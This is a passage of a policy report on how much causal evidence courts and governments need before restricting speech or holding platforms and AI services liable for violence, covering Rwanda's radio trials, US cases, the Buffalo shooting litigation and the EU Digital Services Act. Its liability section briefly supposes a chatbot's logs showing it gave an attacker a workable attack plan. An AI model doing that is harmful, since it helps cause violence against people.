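Incitement to genocide is a crime even if nobody acts on it. When states negotiated the Genocide Convention in 1948, the United States proposed removing incitement from the list of crimes and lost by 27 votes to 16. Many delegates who voted against the proposal argued that a treaty meant to prevent genocide had to cover calls for it that had not yet led to killing. Prosecutors must still prove that the speaker intended genocide and directly called for it. Hate speech without such a call is not enough, but a coded phrase can count as a direct call if its audience understands it that way.

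Instigation is a way of sharing responsibility for another person's crime, so the crime must have happened and the speech must have contributed to it substantially. The speech need not have been necessary for the crime. Suppose two informers separately give a militia the same address, and either tip would have been enough. The victim would still have died if only one of them had informed, but a court could find that both contributed. In this respect the legal test is looser than the counterfactual test researchers use.

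The standard was still hard to meet in practice. The appeal judges identified four cases in which the trial judges had linked killings to broadcasts made before 6 April 1994, when the genocide began. In two, they found insufficient proof of the murders. The victims in the other two were Charles Shamukiga, whom RTLM had mentioned since December 1993, and Daniel Kabaka, whom it had named since mid-March 1994. Both died within days of 6 April. The appeal judges called the link "at the very least, tenuous", because a long gap between broadcast and killing leaves more room for other causes and nobody had shown that the killers heard the broadcasts.

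The appeal judges upheld the link between RTLM's broadcasts and killings for broadcasts after 6 April. RTLM had read out a car's number plate and said the car was carrying rebels, and killers at a roadblock then murdered Désiré Nsunguyinka and three relatives. On 11 April the station told Tutsis who had fled to return home, and a witness's neighbours who did so died that day. In both cases the message was specific and the deaths soon followed. But Nahimana had not disputed these links and Barayagwiza offered no arguments against them, so the appeal was not a very hard test of them.

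The judges thought *Kangura* had probably contributed to the genocide too, but a probable contribution was not enough for a conviction. They also found that several early broadcasts did not prove incitement. A 1 January broadcast encouraged ethnic hatred and a 14 March broadcast named a man's children, but prosecutors had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that either directly called for genocide.

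The appeal judges set aside Nahimana's conviction for genocide. *Three Appeals Chamber Hearings During the Week* (2007) explains that they held him responsible for incitement on air after 6 April because he had failed to punish his journalists. They cut his life sentence to 30 years, while Barayagwiza received 32 years and Ngeze 35. Nahimana's remaining conviction for incitement did not require proof that he had caused any of the deaths Pillay mentioned.

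Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate that RTLM accounted for about a tenth of participation would not have supplied the missing proof, because it covers thousands of perpetrators without identifying any one whom the radio moved to kill. The tribunal's evidence documents a few murders well, but it cannot show how many others the station caused.

### When American governments may restrict speech

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of possible "revengeance" against the government at a rally. Under the ruling, American governments can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. As with incitement to genocide, prosecutors do not have to show that violence followed.

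RTLM's broadcast of a number plate to men at roadblocks would probably meet this test, but the kidnapping videos that circulated around Rainpada for months and most of the posts about refugees on the AfD's page probably would not. Better research on those posts would not help a prosecutor much, because even if a study proved that reading hostile posts for years makes attacks more common, the harm would not be imminent.

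Governments face a different test when they restrict a whole category of protected speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. California had to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. The state admitted it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, and asked the Court to defer to the legislature's prediction. The majority refused, holding that ambiguous proof was not enough.

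Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that nearly all the research showed correlation rather than causation. He added that the effects were tiny, such as children making louder noises a few minutes after playing a violent game. His criticism about causation was too sweeping, because some laboratory studies had assigned games at random and could therefore show a cause. His point about the effects was stronger, since a louder noise in a laboratory is a poor proxy for an assault. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the studies were good enough that the court should respect the legislature's judgement.

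Research on online speech has an advantage over the research in *Brown* because several studies count real attacks and use natural experiments, but it would probably still fail the test in that case. An outage removes a whole platform, so a drop in attacks during outages is weak support for banning one kind of post. The study of Germany's deletion law is more relevant because it measures what happened after a restriction, but the law took effect a week after an election that could explain part of the result.

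German legislators did not have to meet the American standard. Their deletion law required platforms to act on posts that were already illegal, and German criminal law punishes incitement to hatred that is capable of disturbing the public peace, even if no one is attacked. Germany might therefore not need these studies to justify a law, although California might need stronger ones.

### When platforms have to pay

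On 1 January 2017 a gunman from the Islamic State killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American law that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. They alleged that the companies had let the group recruit and raise money on their platforms, and that the companies' recommendation algorithms had helped its material reach users.

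The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the companies' relationship with the group was as distant as their relationship with any other user, and that their algorithms matched content to users regardless of what the content was. The relatives had not alleged that the attacker used the platforms to plan the shooting. A study showing that social media increases terrorism in general would not have been enough. The relatives needed to connect the companies' conduct to this attack, or show that the companies helped the group so systematically that they shared responsibility for everything it did.

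The Buffalo litigation involved a closer link between the platforms and the killer. On 14 May 2022 Payton Gendron, aged 18, murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives sued several companies, alleging that the companies' platforms had radicalised him by recommending racist and violent content, according to the Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). They also alleged that the companies had designed the platforms to be addictive.

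A trial judge let the cases proceed in March 2024, but the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, reversed her decision in July 2025 by three votes to two (*Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2025). Goldman explains in *Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting* that the majority relied on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The majority therefore did not need to decide whether the platforms had caused the shooting.

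On 23 November 2026 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, also ruled for the companies, by four votes to three, and this time causation was central. The majority held that Gendron's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain" (quoted in Reuters, *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting*, 2026). That reasoning applied to Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Reddit. The claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan failed under Section 230 because the plaintiffs had not specified any addictive features (Goldman, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, 2026).

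The majority ruled on proximate cause, which is a limit on legal responsibility, not a finding of fact. A platform might have been necessary for the attack and still not be liable if a mass shooting was not a reasonably foreseeable result of its design. The judges assumed that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true and examined no evidence, so their ruling is not evidence that the recommendations had no effect on Gendron.

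Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, thought the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the platforms were addictive. But she worried that basing liability on a correlation between social media use and any one user's harmful act would "sweep broadly, to say the least". Her concern resembles the problem in the invented country, where posts double the risk of violence but almost every reader stays peaceful. The company can foresee extra attacks among millions of users, but not who will commit them.

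Judge Jenny Rivera, writing for the dissenters, wanted juries to decide whether mass shootings had become common enough to put the companies on notice. The two sides could accept the same estimate of how much violence social media causes. They disagree about whether foreseeing a type of attack is enough to make a platform responsible, or whether a killer's long planning and free choice should end that responsibility.

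The majority limited its ruling to cases in which the allegedly addictive features harmed the attacker rather than the plaintiffs directly. The ruling does not settle the chatbot lawsuits, some of which concern answers that the product itself wrote for the attacker.

A lawyer for one of the Buffalo families said they were considering their legal options (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). In February 2026 some plaintiffs had settled with the maker of a magazine lock, a gun dealer and Gendron's parents (Giffords Law Center, *Patterson, et al. v. Meta, et al*). Gendron is already serving a life sentence under state law and could receive the death penalty in his federal trial, for which jury selection was still under way in late November.

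If a similar case reached trial, the plaintiffs would also have to prove factual cause, usually on the balance of probabilities. Peltz reports that Gendron said in court in 2023 that hatred had motivated him and that he had believed what he read on the internet. His statement is evidence that the material influenced him, but not that he found it because an algorithm recommended it.

When direct evidence is lacking, some American courts use population studies and ask whether exposure more than doubled the risk. In 1995 a federal appeal court did so in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about birth defects and a drug for morning sickness. If *R* is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among others, the probability that exposure caused a particular exposed person's injury is roughly:

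(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

If exposure doubles a risk, the probability that it caused a given case is 50 percent. In Rwanda, full radio reception in a village raised prosecutions there by about 65 percent, so the probability for a perpetrator from such a village is 0.65 ÷ 1.65, or 39 percent. Even if that estimate is exactly right, a randomly chosen perpetrator from such a village probably would have joined in without the radio signal. Without further evidence about the individual, a cause can fail the more-likely-than-not test for every perpetrator, even if it added thousands of them across a country.

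### How scientists judged smoking without a trial

Scientists used observational studies, rather than randomized trials, to investigate whether smoking causes lung cancer. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer and 649 similar hospital patients without it. Only 2 of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Doll and Hill then followed tens of thousands of British doctors and recorded their causes of death.

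The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that a gene might make people both want to smoke and develop cancer. Far-right feeling raises the same kind of objection to the German study. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if such a gene alone explained why smokers had nine times the risk of lung cancer, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody could find a factor that differed so much between the two groups.

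In a 1965 lecture, Hill listed nine things to consider before calling an association causal. He offered them as aids to judgement and did not set a number that an association must satisfy. Plausibility and analogy do little to settle whether online speech causes violence, because both sides can tell a plausible story. Five of the others separate strong evidence from weak.

The evidence on speech falls furthest short of the evidence on smoking in the *strength* of the association. Hill cited lung cancer death rates nine to ten times as high in smokers as in non-smokers. By Cornfield's reasoning, a hidden difference between Rwandan villages could explain a 65 percent increase in prosecutions if it were 1.65 times as common where reception was good. A weak association can be causal, but showing that it is depends much more on the quality of the natural experiment.

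Hill's second consideration, *consistency*, gives a mixed result. Studies in Rwanda, Germany and the United States found increases in violence. They relied on different sources of variation in people's exposure (hills, outages and a festival), so no single flaw is likely to explain all the findings. But Müller and Schwarz carried out both the German and the main American study, VK had no clear average effect in Russia, and insurgent attacks in Iraq fell when mobile coverage expanded. By contrast, the US Surgeon General's committee could cite 36 studies by 1964 that all linked smoking to lung cancer, including 29 that looked back at patients' smoking and 7 that followed smokers forward.

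The evidence is stronger on *timing*. The Twitter festival study and the German Facebook study both give good reason to think that the violence did not come first. But researchers have accepted delays ranging from two days after a tweet to several years after people joined a network, and without an agreed delay it is easier to find violence that fits.

*Dose* has had little testing. Heavy smokers died of lung cancer at twenty to thirty times the rate of non-smokers, well above the rate for smokers in general. Most regressions on speech assume that each extra unit of exposure has the same effect, so they cannot confirm that violence rises with exposure at every level. One exception is the finding that militia violence in Rwanda rose sharply at high levels of radio coverage, but it is hard to interpret. A threshold is plausible if attackers need a crowd, but a gradual rise would also have looked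 like support for a causal effect.

Hill used *experiment* to mean, among other things, seeing whether the harm falls when people remove the suspected cause. Doctors who gave up smoking had lower death rates from lung cancer than those who continued. The nearest equivalent for speech is the apparent fall in attacks after Germany's deletion law, which is useful evidence but only one case.

Hill thought some decisions required stronger proof than others. He would have restricted a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, and replaced a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoyed. In 1965 the US Congress required a health warning on cigarette packets but left adults free to buy cigarettes. By Hill's reasoning, a platform would need less evidence to warn users about a rumour suspected of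 causing violence than a government would need to ban it.

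## How much should be shown before policy acts on AI-amplified harm?

A philosophical argument supports Hill's advice to demand stronger evidence for more burdensome restrictions. No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, a company should have stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

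The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave the decision to others. Rudner had already answered a version of this objection by arguing that someone who reports a probability of 70 percent has accepted the hypothesis that 70 percent is right. Philosophers still disagree about whether that answer works. Either way, a government cannot leave the decision to others, because it has to either act or not.

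Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, adds that researchers favour one kind of error over another long before they report a result. Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists examined liver slides from 50 female rats that had received a medium dose. Using the same slides, pathologists found tumours in 20 of the rats in the first evaluation, 27 in the second and 9 in the third, which the paper industry had requested. Pathologists who count doubtful growths as tumours make needless regulation more likely but reduce the risk to people's health.

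Researchers who count attacks on refugees face doubtful cases too, such as a broken hostel window with no known culprit. The usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance limits false alarms but not missed effects. In the invented country, a one-year study of 20 towns had only an 8 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent rise in attacks. If the rise was real, such a study would usually miss it, and a government that took the null result as reassurance would be wrong. Larger studies reduce both errors, but they cost more. Douglas cites about $3 million for one two-year cancer study of 200 rats.

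### A rule for weighing the two errors

A government that wants to take both errors into account can use a simple rule. It should act when:

p × r × H > C

Here *p* is the probability that the causal claim is true and *H* is the harm if it is. The measure would prevent a share *r* of that harm, and *C* is its total downside, including the lawful speech that people lose. *H* and *C* have to be in the same unit. The measure is worth taking if *p* × *r* × *H* is at least *C*, so the lowest probability that justifies it is *C* ÷ (*r* × *H*).

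Suppose 500 towns in the invented country are exposed to the posts. If the posts triple attacks there, they cause 100 attacks a year. The government values preventing an attack at €200,000, so *H* is €20 million a year, and researchers put *p* at 40 percent. The government is considering three measures: a prompt that asks users to confirm before they share a post about migrants, a law that makes the network delete all hostile posts, and switching the network off.

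| Measure | Share prevented (r) | Yearly cost (C) | Expected benefit (p × r × H) | Lowest p that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prompt | 10% | €0.4 million | €0.8 million | 20% |
| Deletion law | 60% | €9 million | €4.8 million | 75% |
| Switching the network off | 80% | €40 million | €6.4 million | None |

The government should introduce the prompt, although the claim is more likely false than true. It should not pass the deletion law unless better evidence raises *p* to 75 percent. Switching the network off would do more harm than it prevented, even if everyone were certain that the posts caused the attacks.

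Most of the deletion law's cost is lost speech, which no study can value in euros. Someone who valued that speech less, and so put the law's total cost at €4.5 million, would support it at any probability above 37.5 percent. Two people can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about the law. The estimate of harm matters just as much. If the winner's curse has doubled it, the true *H* is €10 million and the prompt only breaks even.

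The rule also gives the wrong answer if the harm does not match the measure. Suppose the government wants to replace the ranked feed with a chronological one, at a cost of €1.5 million a year. Ranking accounts for 5 of the 30 attacks per 100 exposed towns, or 25 attacks a year, which makes *H* €5 million. If the new feed would prevent all 25, it is worth its cost when *p* is above 30 percent. An official who mistakenly used all 100 attacks would set the threshold at 7.5 percent. Here *p* is also the probability that ranking adds to violence, which may be much lower than the probability that the posts do.

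### Where the rule breaks down

Nobody knows *p*, and a statistically significant result does not establish it. Suppose one in five claims about speech and violence is true, and researchers test 100 of them at the 5 percent significance level in studies with 30 percent power. They will detect 6 of the 20 true effects and report about 4 false alarms from the other 80, so 60 percent of their positive findings will be right. With 8 percent power, the figure is under 30 percent. Both figures are far below the 95 percent certainty that people often attribute to a finding at the 5 percent level.

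A government can use a range instead. If experts' estimates of *p* run from 10 to 60 percent, the deletion law fails the test at every value, but whether the prompt passes depends on which experts are right.

Rare disasters are harder to handle. Under the rule, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that posts will set off a massacre of a thousand people counts the same as one certain death a year. Many people would give up more to avoid the massacre, since it would also destroy a community and might start a war. Under a common form of the precautionary principle, governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting to prevent severe and irreversible harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before exploding on its tenth in 1986. The good record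 had made engineers less attentive to safety warnings.

But restrictions can also do irreversible harm. An internet shutdown can stop people from warning one another about an approaching army, and a government may keep the power to block posts long after the emergency that justified it. The case for precaution is therefore much stronger for measures that are easy to reverse than for severe ones. It is also stronger when someone has identified a specific danger, as the Challenger engineers had, than when a disaster is merely conceivable.

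The rule also adds up gains and losses across different people. It would allow a government to silence a small group if that prevented enough attacks, or a platform to leave a minority in danger if enough other users enjoyed the feed that endangered them. People who think of free expression and physical safety as rights reject both trades. Policymakers could respect this objection by discarding measures that violate someone's rights and using the rule only to choose among the rest, though people will disagree about which measures to discard.

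### What waiting is worth

Suppose a study could establish within a year whether the posts cause attacks. At a *p* of 40 percent, the deletion law would lose an expected €4.2 million a year, so the government should not pass it now. If the study found that the posts do cause attacks, the law would gain €3 million a year. The study is therefore worth an expected €1.2 million (40 percent of €3 million) for each year the law would be in force.

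The calculation is different for the share prompt, which already has an expected gain of €0.4 million a year. A study would raise that to €0.64 million by letting the government drop the prompt if the claim turned out to be false. Waiting a year for the study would forgo €0.4 million, which the extra €0.24 million a year would then take about 20 months to recover. The government would do better to introduce the prompt at once and study it while it is in use. Introducing it first in randomly chosen towns would delay some of the benefit but provide a fair comparison.

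Waiting for more evidence is useful only if someone is running a study that could change the decision. The one-year feed trial described earlier, with 100 towns in each group, had about a 10 percent chance of detecting the effect of ranking. A government that waited for its results would probably lose a year and learn very little. Often there is no study, because the company that could provide the data refuses to share it, as Facebook did with the United Nations investigators in Myanmar.

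### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues called for AI policy based on scientific evidence. They accept that current understanding of AI risks is limited, but argue that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard", because laws passed without understanding a risk may do more harm than good. They also want research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that from existing technology. The investor Martin Casado went further that year, arguing that governments should keep the existing rules until they understand the marginal risks.

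Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies publish what suits them, researchers study what is easy to measure, and many AI researchers receive money from the companies that regulation would affect. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect some dangers that nobody has been able to study. Casper and colleagues also point out that the 2024 statement did not disclose that five of its seventeen signatories had ties to companies. A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong, and the fuller version published in 2025 did disclose such ties.

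The most useful part of their reply is the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because requirements to assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such requirements and found that all seven jurisdictions they examined could adopt more of them.

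The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. By 2025, Bommasani and his colleagues were recommending that companies publish more about their safety practices, that governments monitor harm after a product's release, and that the law protect outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith. They also warned that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation. The two groups still disagree, mainly about how strong the evidence should be before governments restrict what a company may build or sell.

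Casper and colleagues rely heavily on the comparison with tobacco, and quote a former head of research at British American Tobacco who called demands for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is only partly convincing for online speech. The tobacco companies were denying a risk that dozens of studies had already confirmed, whereas studies of speech and violence are few and their results conflict. *Smokescreen*, an AI Frontiers essay that shares the worry about corporate influence, notes that some leaders of AI companies, unlike the tobacco companies, publicise the dangers of their own products, and that they may do so to gain influence over how governments regulate them.

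The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which experts from more than 30 countries advised on, describes the problem of deciding when to act as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The problem is worse for AI because systems change faster than researchers can study their effects. The report finds that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, and that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. It makes no policy recommendations, but this evidence, which concerns beliefs rather than attacks, supports monitoring such use more than prohibiting it.

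More recent work also favours collecting evidence first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, calls on governments to set up "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure". This would mostly cover developers of advanced AI models, so it could produce data on chatbots but would reveal little about how social networks rank posts.

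### What civil libertarians fear

Civil libertarians have a different reason for demanding strong evidence. Almost any angry political speech will be correlated with violence somewhere, so a government that may restrict speech based on a correlation can restrict nearly any speech. It can also choose which correlations to act on. Indian officials have justified internet shutdowns by citing dangerous rumours, and the same shutdowns silenced people protesting against the government.

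Enforcement also suppresses lawful speech. Suppose a network carries 10 million posts about migrants a year, and 1 percent of them incite violence. Software that catches 90 percent of the inciting posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the lawful ones will remove 90,000 inciting posts and 495,000 lawful ones. Users who notice this may stop discussing migration, and nobody can count the posts they would have written.

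Supporters of restrictions can reply that hateful posts silence people too. A migrant who closes her account after receiving threats has lost her freedom to speak on the network, and that loss should also be counted. This argument is strongest for threats against particular people and weaker for general hostility towards a group, because a rule broad enough to remove such hostility will also remove much ordinary political argument.

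The objection is weaker against process rules, but these rules have downsides too. Casper and colleagues describe the main downside of registering AI systems as some unnecessary paperwork. Records of what people read online are much more sensitive than a company's registration form, because they can reveal people's politics, religion or health. A data-access rule for social networks therefore needs safeguards, such as releasing only totals for each town.

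### A graded standard

The standard below is this report's own proposal. It applies the decision rule to six kinds of measure and asks for more evidence as the cost to lawful speech rises:

| Measure | What somebody has to show | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and data access | Attackers used the system, and only the company's data can show whether it mattered | Documented cases, audits, published or leaked company figures |
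| Cheap, reversible design changes | The design spreads hostile posts further, and the platform probably raises violence | A feed audit and one sound natural experiment that counts attacks |
| Costly or permanent design changes | The ranking system or AI tool itself raises violence | A trial that randomises whole towns, or a staggered rollout |
| Removal of lawful posts | This kind of post raises violence, and removing it reduces violence | Two or more natural experiments with different weaknesses, and an evaluation of an actual removal rule |
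| Liability | The company's conduct contributed to a particular attack | Logs, timing and testimony, with population studies as support |
| Bans | The platform or tool causes a large share of violence, and milder measures have failed | Replicated studies from the country concerned |

What attackers read or typed is weak evidence of what caused their attacks, but it is enough to justify asking a company for data. The data may be the only way to find out whether online activity contributed. If it did not, the request will have taken some staff time and created a privacy risk that safeguards can reduce.

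Design changes leave every post available, so they restrict speech less than deletion does. A limit on forwarding is easy to lift if it fails. A permanent ban on personalised ranking would affect everyone who finds the ranked feed useful, and a chronological feed can spread unreliable news further, as the 2020 Facebook experiment found. A government should therefore have evidence about ranking itself before imposing such a ban.

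Removing a particular kind of message requires evidence about that kind, which a study of outages cannot provide. An evaluation of a deletion law provides much closer evidence, but one such evaluation cannot rule out the effects of every other change at the time. The standard does not cover posts that are already illegal, such as a message telling a crowd where to find somebody, and a platform should remove those at once.

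Liability concerns a single past attack, so an average effect across a country cannot settle it. A chatbot's logs might show that it gave the attacker a workable plan that he had failed to find elsewhere. They would be less informative if he had made the plan before he opened an account. A duty to report alarming conversations to the police, by contrast, concerns people who have not attacked anybody, most of whom never will. Its supporters should therefore have to show how many reports prevent violence and how many send the police to innocent people.

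This standard has a serious drawback. If posts raise attacks by 5 percent, researchers may never be able to detect the increase, and governments that follow the standard will leave the posts up while some people get hurt. For removals and bans, the standard allows that error to avoid suppressing harmless speech on a large scale. Someone who gives more weight to the victims could reasonably ask for one natural experiment instead of two.

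A high standard of proof could reward secrecy, because a company that withholds its data makes claims about its product harder to prove. If a company refuses a reasonable request for data, regulators should be able to order the cheaper design changes on weaker evidence. They should not be able to order the removal of lawful posts on weaker evidence, because the users who wrote them had no part in the refusal.

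### Testing it on the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. About 25 services qualify, according to Bruns's (2026) conference talk notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*. ChatGPT recently joined them, classified as a search engine because the act has no category for large AI services.

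These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The list of risks in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of the relevant articles, includes "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on public security. It also includes harm to freedom of expression, so a company has to consider the harm from removing posts as well as from leaving them up. According to FRA's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), the EU rights agency's copy of the act, the assessments must reflect the "severity and probability" of each risk, which are *H* and *p* in the decision rule.

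Requiring companies to assess a merely foreseeable risk fits the graded standard, because an assessment restricts nobody's speech. But the act also requires them to reduce the risks they find, without specifying which causal claim they must establish first. A platform could respond to a foreseeable risk of violence by adding a share prompt or by deleting thousands of lawful posts. The act requires such measures to be proportionate and effective and to take account of fundamental rights. The graded standard would also require evidence that a category of lawful posts causes violence before a platform deletes the whole category for that reason.

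Companies also carry out the assessments themselves, and they have little reason to look hard for evidence that their own ranking system leads to attacks. Regulators have also had other priorities. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, is mostly about children's safety and addictive design.

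Of the act's provisions, the rules on data access fit the proposal best, and they offer two routes. One gives researchers access to data that is already public. The other lets researchers vetted by national authorities request internal data, including the recommendations users received, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*. Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, also list exposure logs and moderation records. With exposure logs, researchers could count how many people in each German municipality saw hostile posts about refugees each week. Müller and Schwarz had to estimate this from profiles they looked up by hand.

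In practice, access to data has come slowly. For *Regulating pressing systemic risks*, a study conducted in 2024, researchers sent 27 requests across all the member states and obtained no meaningful data. One authority rejected requests that were not in its national language. The system was still incomplete then, because the detailed rules for internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025, as Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported. But progress remained slow afterwards. By 19 May 2026 the authorities had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The applications mainly concerned subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features.

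Access also varies by company. X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to Snurblog, which cites a tracker based on researchers' own accounts. Applications may differ in quality, so the gap does not prove that X was less willing to cooperate. However, the Commission has fined X for breaking the act, and in July 2026 it approved the company's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

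Even if every application succeeded, the data would answer only some of the questions in the graded standard. The internal-data route covers risks within the EU, so it would not help researchers study lynchings in India or killings in Myanmar. Attacks are rare, so studies of them would still have low statistical power even with better exposure records. The act entitles researchers to see what a platform has recorded, but not to require it to randomise a feed across towns. If a company changes its ranking system in some places before others, researchers could use the records to compare attacks in the two groups. Without such a staggered change, the trial that would justify a costly change to ranking still depends on the company's consent.
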